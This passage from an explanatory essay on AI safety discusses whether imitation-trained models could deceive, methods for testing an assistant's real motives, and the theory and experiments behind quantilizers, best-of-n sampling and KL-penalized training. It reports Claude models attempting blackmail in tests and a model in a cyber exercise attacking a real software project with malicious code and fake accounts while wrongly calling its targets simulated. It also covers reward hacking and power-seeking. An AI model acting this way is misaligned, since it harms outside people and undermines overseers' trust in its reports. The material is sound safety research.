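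Their first objection is that such an agent would need beliefs that imitation doesn't require: that the world continues after the next weight update, that its outputs will affect that world, and that some future network counts as itself. Their second objection is that training would gradually remove the agent. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the answer. They write that "a rock could do that," so training would gradually put the agent's weights to better use. Similarly, a network that recognized both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognize music if it were then trained only on pictures.

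Cohen and Hutter say that the second objection isn't decisive, because it depends on the network's design. They also point out that Hubinger and his coauthors claimed only that deception *could* happen, and took their examples from reinforcement learning. The first objection looks weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because their training text contains a great deal about how companies train and release language models. But a model could know those facts without having a goal that makes use of them. Neither side offers an experiment on a pure imitator, so the question remains open.

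#### Attention, subroutines, demons and characters

Two more of the arguments come from Yudkowsky. In 2008 he argued that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, that such decisions serve a goal, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with control of the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part directing the network's attention has only ever affected a computation. On the simplest account, its influence ends when the computation does, so it has no reason to plan for the world, however much it knows about it. This answer applies less well when a company keeps retraining its assistant on mailboxes the assistant has helped to run, because those records show what its outputs led to.

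In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the part doing the planning would pursue goals of its own. It might work out which emails and payments would get some computers manufactured, but its plan is only a set of numbers in memory until something carries it out. The gap between planning and acting is smaller for an assistant with tools, because the surrounding software sends what the model writes. But if the imitation is good, the model writes what the user would have written.

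Christiano's argument, from 2016, concerns extremely powerful predictors and has little bearing on an email assistant. Such a predictor would consider many explanations of its data, including some in which intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting data that happen to match ours. The beings hope that a predictor somewhere will come to rely on their data, so that they can then slip in a false "human" action that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth influencing, and that an explanation that picks our world from the same list but leaves out the beings fits just as well and is simpler. Christiano claims only that his argument might be right for the systems people will build, and Cohen and Hutter write that they have struggled to pin down the remaining disagreement.

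The last argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a story and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would produce a plan that works only in fiction. This is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't help with smaller crimes that any author knows how to commit, such as the blackmail that some Claude models attempted in test scenarios.

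### How human do safe motives need to be?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods produce a tangle of alien drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives would be catastrophic. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith agrees that current AIs may well have strange motives but doubts that this will lead to catastrophe. He argues that an AI needs nearly perfect values if it is going to optimize the entire future, but an AI that follows instructions only needs to reject the harmful options it actually encounters, and it can do so for reasons that aren't human.

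The spreadsheet rule in the email example is a bad reason to protect salaries, but it would be good enough if the assistant also had odd rules that happened to cover pasted figures, screenshots and every other way it could reveal the salaries. Carlsmith uses the example of image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use. He also complains that people treat bizarre AI behavior as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

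Human motives wouldn't be sufficient either. Carlsmith notes that the traditional argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with ideal human scruples, because an AI with enough routes to power may have one that breaks none of its rules. He therefore wants developers to limit what an AI can do as well as what it wants to do.

People find it harder to predict how an alien motive will apply in a new situation, and Carlsmith thinks that relying on such motives in AIs smarter than humans "seems extremely dangerous." His view makes the assessor's job somewhat easier, because it requires that someone can tell when the assistant's restraint will fail, not that the assistant thinks like its user.

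### What models do and what they say they do

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match how it actually did so. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the answer, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, these paths gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

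The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition. Its explanation accurately imitated a human one but misdescribed how the model had reached its answer. People also misdescribe how they reach their answers. Likewise, an email assistant that says it withheld the salary file "because salaries are private" may just be giving the explanation its user would have given.

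Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation by building a more readable approximation of the network and following which internal features affected which others. They could then check a proposed explanation by suppressing or activating features and watching the output change. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and handling a day's mail is much more complicated than doing a single sum.

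### Centaur and the 256 digits

Psychologists have tried to build a general imitator of human choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. They presented Centaur as a step toward a unified model of human cognition.

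Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, looked for things that Centaur could do and people couldn't. In a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven digits, it could recall 256. In a test of reaction time, it could produce reaction times of one millisecond, far less than a nerve signal takes to get from the eye to the hand.

Centaur can still usefully predict choices in experiments like those it trained on. But the critics showed, with tasks that were easy to set up, that its success at prediction wasn't good evidence that it worked as people do. Their results also illustrated Yudkowsky's narrower claim that fitting human data doesn't remove an ability humans lack unless the data include situations where people visibly fail because they lack it.

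### A model that called an attack harmful and attacked

The most detailed evidence on how a model's actions differ from its answers comes from an accident during a hacking exercise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the testers had turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

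UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, an attack on a software project unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. The institute wanted to know whether this mistaken belief explained the attack.

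*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

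After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

Mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 such clearly invalid arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack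 of ability doesn't explain them.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in just three models.

None of this is evidence about a pure imitator, because Mythos 5 had a great deal of training after it learned to predict text. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training to complete tasks caused the problem, but they call their evidence fairly indirect because they don't know the details of the training. Humans also sometimes fail to do what they say is right, so the gap between the model's words and actions isn't inhuman in itself. Assessors can learn mostly about method from the replay, since this model would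 have passed a questionnaire about right and wrong.

Newer Anthropic models did better, but it's hard to tell why. In a separate set of 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The newer models also recognized much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Here too, the model showed knowledge when questioned that it hadn't used while working.

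### Tests an assessor can run

The easiest test is to ask the assistant to do things that the user can't, such as repeating a 256-digit number after one reading. Centaur did not pass this test. If the assistant can do them, it works differently from the user, though it isn't necessarily dangerous. If it can't do them, that proves very little, because a good imitator would fail on purpose. The assessor can learn a bit more by telling the assistant to stop imitating the user and do its best. If it then succeeds, its earlier failure was part of the imitation.

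Moving the coin is more directly relevant to safety. For the salary file, the assessor lists the rules that could have produced the user's record (protect salaries, never attach spreadsheets, never reply to that supplier) and writes messages for which those rules call for different responses. Asking for the figures in the body of an email separates the first two rules, because only the first forbids sending them that way. This test can conclusively reject a bad rule, but it covers only the rules that somebody thought of, and the assistant may have learned another one.

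An assessor can also use AISI's replay method. She saves a simulated workday just before a risky action, then asks the assistant about the action in some copies and lets it continue in others. If it calls the action wrong when asked but takes it when left to continue, its answers can't replace tests of its behavior. She should also add the relevant facts to the simulation one at a time. A careful user would stop after a single line saying that the recipient works for a supplier, so an assistant that needs ten such lines before it stops is responding to something else. A clean result is weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, 25 runs without a leak show only that the leak rate is below about 12%, and that assumes the assistant didn't recognize the test.

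Looking inside the network gives the most direct evidence. If researchers find a feature that is active when the assistant withholds the salary file, they can check whether it also responds to other private information or only to spreadsheets. They can then suppress the feature and see whether the assistant sends the file. If it does, the feature affects the decision in the cases they tried, but the assistant might still reach the same decision in other ways. For most behavior, nobody can yet produce an explanation this complete.

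The assessor can learn more from all of these tests if she can repeat them on saved copies from each stage of training: the base model, the model trained on the user's mail, and the model after reinforcement learning. If only the last copy calls a leak harmful and then leaks, reinforcement learning probably caused the inconsistency. The company might then keep the earlier copy as its reference and look for a safer way to improve on it.

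## Quantilizers, which sample from the better part of the reference

A perfect imitator of the user handles her email exactly as well as she does. A company that wants better results needs an assistant that favors some of her actions over others. An assistant that maximizes a proxy, such as how soon messages leave the inbox, deletes everything. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also favors actions that score well on the proxy, but with a fixed limit on how much it favors them.

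### The rule and its guarantee

To build a $q$-quantilizer, rank the actions by their proxy score $U$ and go down the list from the top until the actions covered have a total reference probability of $q$. Let $u$ be the score at that point. The quantilizer's policy is

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\rho(a)/q & \text{if } U(a)>u\\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{if } U(a)=u\\ 0 & \text{if } U(a)<u\end{cases}$$

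If several actions tie at $u$, they can split the remaining probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. Setting $q=1$ gives plain imitation. As $q$ approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes closer to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the reference ever takes. This is why the 0.1-quantilizer in the supplier example deletes ten times as many messages as its user does.

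An assistant can do this without listing every possible action:

1. Draw $N$ actions from the reference, or from an imitator that stands in for it.
2. Score each one with the proxy.
3. Keep the best $qN$, rounded up.
4. Pick one of those at random and carry it out.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that the total variation distance between this procedure and the exact quantilizer is at most $1/N$.

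The safety guarantee takes three lines. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which nobody needs to know:

$$\begin{aligned}Q(a)&\le \rho(a)/q\\ Q(a)\,c(a)&\le \rho(a)\,c(a)/q\\ \mathbb{E}_Q[c]&\le \mathbb{E}_\rho[c]/q\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because actions above the threshold get probability exactly $\rho(a)/q$ and actions below it get zero. An action at the threshold gets at most $\rho(a)/q$, since the actions at or above the threshold have a total reference probability of at least $q$. The second line follows from multiplying both sides by the cost, which must be non-negative to preserve the inequality, and the third from summing over all actions.

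A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of its reference, however bad the proxy is. If $c$ is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the last line is the bound for a likelihood-ratio cap of $1/q$. Such a cap protects against rare disasters much better than a KL budget does.

### Why Taylor's rule is the best of its kind

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. Suppose we know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the reference is at most $k$. If a policy makes some action $M$ times as likely as the reference does, the hidden cost could come entirely from that action. The average cost would then be $k$ under the reference and $Mk$ under the policy. Guaranteeing an average cost of at most $k/q$ therefore requires keeping every ratio at or below $1/q$. Within that limit, the quantilizer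 gets the highest expected proxy score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

The theorem is about the worst case. A designer who knows more about the hidden cost, for example that deleting mail is the main danger, can do better by forbidding deletion and optimizing over the remaining actions.

The theorem also assumes that actions can turn out worse than their proxy score but not better. Carey (2019) dropped this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses do, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

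Imitation wins in that last case because the reference's hidden benefits may offset its hidden costs. Suppose the user signs a bad contract in 1% of her decisions, losing \$10,000 each time, and makes a friendly phone call in another 1%, saving \$10,000 each time. She breaks even on average. If the proxy ranks the contract first and the call last, a 0.1-quantilizer signs bad contracts 10% of the time and never phones anyone, so it loses \$1,000 per decision on average.

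The choice of $q$ depends on how large the hidden cost is. Suppose the reference's plans have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and their hidden cost averages 0.5 on the same scale:

| $q$ | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

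Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy score by 4.5 points but lowers the guarantee by 40.5. A developer who watches only the proxy will see steady improvement down the table. The best $q$ here is $\sqrt{k/50}$, so developers have to estimate $k$ from data to find it.

A reader of the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested skipping the very top and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This band also holds a tenth of the reference's behavior, so the cap is still 10, but the proxy score is lower. It's an improvement only if the designer has reason to think the hidden cost is concentrated in the top 5%.

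### Many choices in a row

Suppose the reference causes a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 choices. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes one in at most 1 of every 1,000. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster can reach

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%,$$

compared with about 9.5% for the reference. The expected number of disasters is still only ten times as high (1 instead of 0.1), so the theorem holds, but few people would call the assistant safe.

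Repetition raises the risk more when the harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose a fraud works only if the assistant gives in on five messages in a row. The user gives in 1% of the time, so the fraud succeeds against her once in 10 billion attempts. If giving in scores well on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that applies the rule to each message separately gives in 10% of the time, and the fraud succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. In general, a quantilizer applied this way can be up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as the user to produce a given sequence of $T$ actions. For a day of fifty messages, that factor is $10^{50}$.

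The alternative is to quantilize whole plans. The assistant could simulate many complete days in the user's style, score them, and pick at random from the best tenth. No day is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference, so the five-message fraud isn't either. Like any cap on a whole day, this leaves little freedom for each message (a factor of about 1.05 if the factor of ten is spread evenly over fifty messages). The assistant also needs a good simulator, because it can't try out a thousand days on real suppliers.

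A plan also has to cover what to do when a supplier gives an unexpected reply, so in practice it is a policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, treats the case where the designer knows how the environment responds but the reward includes a hidden penalty. The best quantilizing policy can choose each action from the current situation alone. An algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time, so the computation needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The post concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization in this setting.

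### Best-of-n sampling

Developers already use a method similar to quantilization called *best-of-n sampling*. A model writes $n$ responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This is the four-step procedure above with $N=n$ and only one response kept.

On average, an action $a$ appears $n\rho(a)$ times among the $n$ samples. The probability of returning it can't exceed that average, so best-of-n never makes any action more than $n$ times as likely as the reference does. The same argument applies to the general procedure, where each kept sample is chosen with probability at most $1/(qN)$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, however large $N$ is.

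Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution. If $F(a)$ is the probability that one sample scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, then with no tied scores

$$\pi_n(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n.$$

Best-of-$n$ picks $a$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples is $a$ and none scores higher. For the supplier's message, best-of-16 deletes with probability $1-0.99^{16}\approx 14.9\%$, just under the 16% cap.

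They also corrected a formula that many researchers had used for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference. The formula gives an upper bound, not the exact value:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\rho)\le \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 1.8 nats for $n=16$. The true value can be far lower when a few responses are very common. With two equally likely responses it never exceeds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the supplier example, the divergence for best-of-16 is only about 0.45 nats.

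Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with $q=1/16$ have the same cap, but the quantilizer uses it more fully. If each response is rare, best-of-16 beats a fresh sample from the reference on the proxy about 94.1% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the quantilizer. Best-of-16 does worse because about 36% of the time none of its samples comes from the top sixteenth. However, it has a lower KL divergence from the reference, while the quantilizer's can reach $\ln 16\approx 2.8$ nats.

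The two methods differ more when a developer draws many samples. With best-of-n, extra samples raise the cap and therefore the risk. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) includes a proof based on a bad response that the reward model overrates. Drawing more samples makes this response more likely to appear, and best-of-n always picks it when it does. A quantilizer can draw a million samples and keep the cap at 16, because the extra samples only make its estimate of the threshold more precise.

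Sriraman and Block derived the quantilizer by looking for the policy with the highest proxy reward after a penalty on any probability above $M$ times the reference's. They proved that this policy samples from the top $1/M$ of the reference. Their bound on its performance doesn't get worse as $N$ grows, whereas their bound for best-of-n does. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when nobody needs that property, because both methods need tuning and otherwise perform similarly.

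### Experiments with quantilizers

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some places. Their quantilizing agent explores everywhere, picks a random place from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. They proved that if at most 0.1% of places have a false reward, the agent loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward. An ordinary maximizer can lose nearly all of it under the same conditions. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any place and stay there, and that high rewards are fairly common.

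They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The quantilizer's ranges cover three thresholds, and the last column is what a perfectly random pick among the goal tiles and the faulty one would earn:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard maximizer) | Softmax (a randomized version) | Quantilizer | Random pick |
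|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did far better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run, since a run that settles on the faulty tile earns almost nothing. The quantilizer also needs good options to outnumber bad ones. With a single goal tile, it did worse than picking at random between the two high-scoring tiles.

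Softmax is also random, but it randomizes over moves instead of places. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which nearly every move leads to the faulty place, so random moves end up there. Sampling evenly from all high-scoring policies fails similarly, because a thousand policies may all collect their reward from the same faulty place. Taylor's version weights actions by how often the reference takes them. Listing a thousand variants of a dangerous action doesn't make it more likely, because the variants share the total probability the reference gives them.

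Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three games. In each game, the agent's proxy left out part of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers were networks trained by behavior cloning on only the demonstrations that scored best on the proxy.

| Game and demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
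| Hopper (a one-legged robot), 3,835 | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q=0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball, 380 | Points scored | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. Pinball was the only game where the theorem applied, because trapping the ball could only make the true score lower than the proxy. Carey suggests that the practical versions lose some of the guarantee because they learn from a sample of demonstrations and copy them imperfectly. The best Hopper quantilizer learned from only about 38 demonstrations, so a small sample doesn't always prevent good performance.

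The most relevant recent test used best-of-n on simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a checking program simulated each one, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the checker.

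Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with a perfect checker and to 47.0% with a faulty one. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion rose to 82% at 30 proposals and fell to 70% at 75. The size of that drop is quite uncertain, since there were only 50 runs at each setting and the researchers picked the group because it showed the effect.

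Their analysis of individual decisions is stronger evidence about the cause. They replayed the same situations with a rule that considered only movements the checker predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. A longer list contains more unsafe movements that score well and look safe to the checker, and no filter based on the checker's predictions can catch them.

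Softer selection, in which the robot chose at random with a preference for high scores instead of always taking the top proposal, helped a little. At the best setting for each type of error, safe completion rose by 4.3 and 4.4 percentage points for the two types in which the checker was wrong about the arm's response, and by 1.3 points when it was wrong about where objects were. These gains are only suggestive, because with 600 runs per setting the standard error of such a difference is nearly 3 points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer benefit in small language models, where a tuned version of soft selection reached best-of-n's peak reward without the later decline.

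Neither experiment tests the guarantee that makes quantilizers attractive. Soft selection differs from quantilization because it still favors the very highest scores and gives even low-scoring proposals some chance. The robots also made a new choice every five steps for up to 200 steps, so any distortion could compound up to forty times.

### Where a trusted reference comes from

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, but an agent that searches for the most extreme apple may end up choosing among only bad ones. Demski and Garrabrant then ask where a trusted heap would come from.

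The obvious candidate for the reference is a language model trained on human text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, suggests prompting the model to write as a good and capable person doing a task, then sampling many times and keeping the best results. The post warns that as $q$ falls, the model may start to write as people more capable than any who exist, and eventually as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. It concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than its reference.

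That is correct, and the theorem quantifies the added danger. If deceptive characters make up a share $p$ of the reference's output and always score best, they make up $p/q$ of the quantilizer's. With $q = 0.1$, a share of one in a million becomes one in 100,000, and a share of 10% becomes 100%. One commenter on the post argues that the statistical tradeoff matters less than whether the training data are safe, and that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from.

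Sampling also takes a lot of computation for the selection it provides. Keeping the best of about 1,000 samples takes 1,000 times the computation of drawing one, but is equivalent to halving the range of choices only ten times. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes quantilizers as unlikely to provide enough safety to justify their drawbacks, because they limit an agent's planning and execution generally.

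### Delegation and power

Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that quantilizers would *tile*, that is, build other quantilizers when they create new agents or modify themselves. Nothing in the rule favors doing so. For example, a quick way to clear an inbox is to write a program that clears it by any means, and that program would be a maximizer.

MIRI answers that delegating to a maximizer would be bizarre under the reference, so the quantilizer would rarely do it. If the user would set up a maximizer on one day in a million, a quantilizer that plans whole days with $q=0.1$ does so on at most one day in 100,000. The theorem also counts any harm the maximizer later does as harm from setting it up. This answer was more convincing in 2015 than it is now that people routinely hand tasks to AI agents. If the user would hand her inbox to an aggressive agent on 5% of days, the quantilizer may do so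 on up to 50% of days.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise a broader problem. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by letting people shut it down and three others by staying on. One of those three comes first in three-quarters of the possible rankings of the four outcomes. An agent that picks its top outcome stays on under most goals because staying on leaves more outcomes open. Turner and Tadepalli proved that this tendency applies to many decision rules whose choices change when their goals change, including quantilizers, not just maximizers.

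For a quantilizer, the result depends on the reference. If the reference picks the four outcomes equally often, a 0.25-quantilizer behaves exactly like the maximizer. If the reference instead accepts shutdown 97% of the time and picks each of the other outcomes 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer accepts shutdown at least 70% of the time under any goal. Even if the proxy ranks shutdown last, staying on makes up only 3 percentage points of the top 10% of the reference's behavior, and shutdown makes up the other 7. With $q=0.03$, the quantilizer might never accept shutdown. So a quantilizer can be safe in this respect if its reference strongly favors giving up power, but a reference made from ordinary human behavior may not.

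### When to prefer a quantilizer to plain imitation

A quantilizer is worth using when the reference already does the job well some of the time and the proxy scores those attempts highest. If the user writes an excellent reply one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer might write one nearly every time, but no value of $q$ will help if she never writes one.

The harm that worries the designer must also be much rarer under the reference than $q$. If the reference leaks the salary file one day in a million, a tenfold increase still leaves leaks rare, but if it leaks the file one day in thirty, the same increase could mean a leak one day in three. The assistant should make few separate choices or be able to simulate and score whole plans. The proxy should mostly err by overrating bad actions. If it also misses much of what the user does well, as with the friendly phone calls, imitation is the safer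 choice.

A company can check some of this before deployment by drawing 1,000 simulated days from the imitator, mixing the 100 that score best with 100 picked at random, and asking people who know the job to judge them without knowing which are which. If the judges don't prefer the high-scoring days, the company should keep the plain imitator, since the quantilizer would add risk without any benefit. If they do, they should also look for faults that are more common among the high-scoring days, which the quantilizer would amplify. A hundred days won't reveal a one-in-a-million leak, so the company still has to rely on the cap and an estimate of how often the reference leaks to limit that risk.

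## Penalizing distance from the reference during training

To avoid the extra compute of drawing many replies and sending only one, most developers change the model itself through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The penalty has no parameter like $q$ that directly limits each action, so how much protection it gives depends on the rewards.

### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

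$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence from the reference. Collecting everything under one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(a)=\frac{\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

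where $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every policy, and the remaining divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference with each action reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps.

Suppose a reward model scores the email assistant's replies. Honest replies earn 1. Telling a supplier that a problem is solved when it isn't earns 2, because such replies sound so helpful, and the user does this in one reply in a thousand. The optimal policy does it with probability

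$$\frac{0.001\,e^{2/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{2/\beta}+0.999\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | False replies | KL divergence from the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

The change is abrupt. False replies become the majority once $\beta$ falls below $1/\ln 999\approx 0.145$. If the user told this lie once in a million replies instead, the threshold would be about 0.072, so making the exploit a thousand times rarer only halves the threshold.

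How strongly $\beta$ constrains the policy also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the rewards span a range $R$, no action is more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference. This caps the likelihood ratio, but the cap is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and $R=1$, and many reward models have no fixed range.

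### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this solution as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence for each reply, and training approximates the posterior. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the lie, and few reward models are reliable enough to justify that ratio.

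This reading also explains why developers want a penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and cite cases in translation, summarization and dialogue where models became repetitive and less fluent. The same reading separates two kinds of failure. If $\pi^*$ produces lies, the developer needs a better reward or a larger $\beta$, because training that approximates $\pi^*$ more closely will produce more lies. If $\pi^*$ is fine but the trained model lies, the training has not approximated $\pi^*$ closely enough.

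Under the Bayesian reading, uncertainty about a reply's reward makes the reply more attractive. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over that distribution gives an effective reward of $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. If an adversary instead chooses the reward distribution, with a KL penalty for departing from the original, the effective reward is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective reward of 2.25 on the first reading and −0.25 on the second. The pessimistic version is safer here, but it needs accurate estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, and a variance estimated from five reward models is typically off by about 71%.

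### What happened when researchers measured it

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Human judgments cost too much for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

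The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model and the method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats and then tested it successfully at 10, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the reference, because its slope goes to infinity there.

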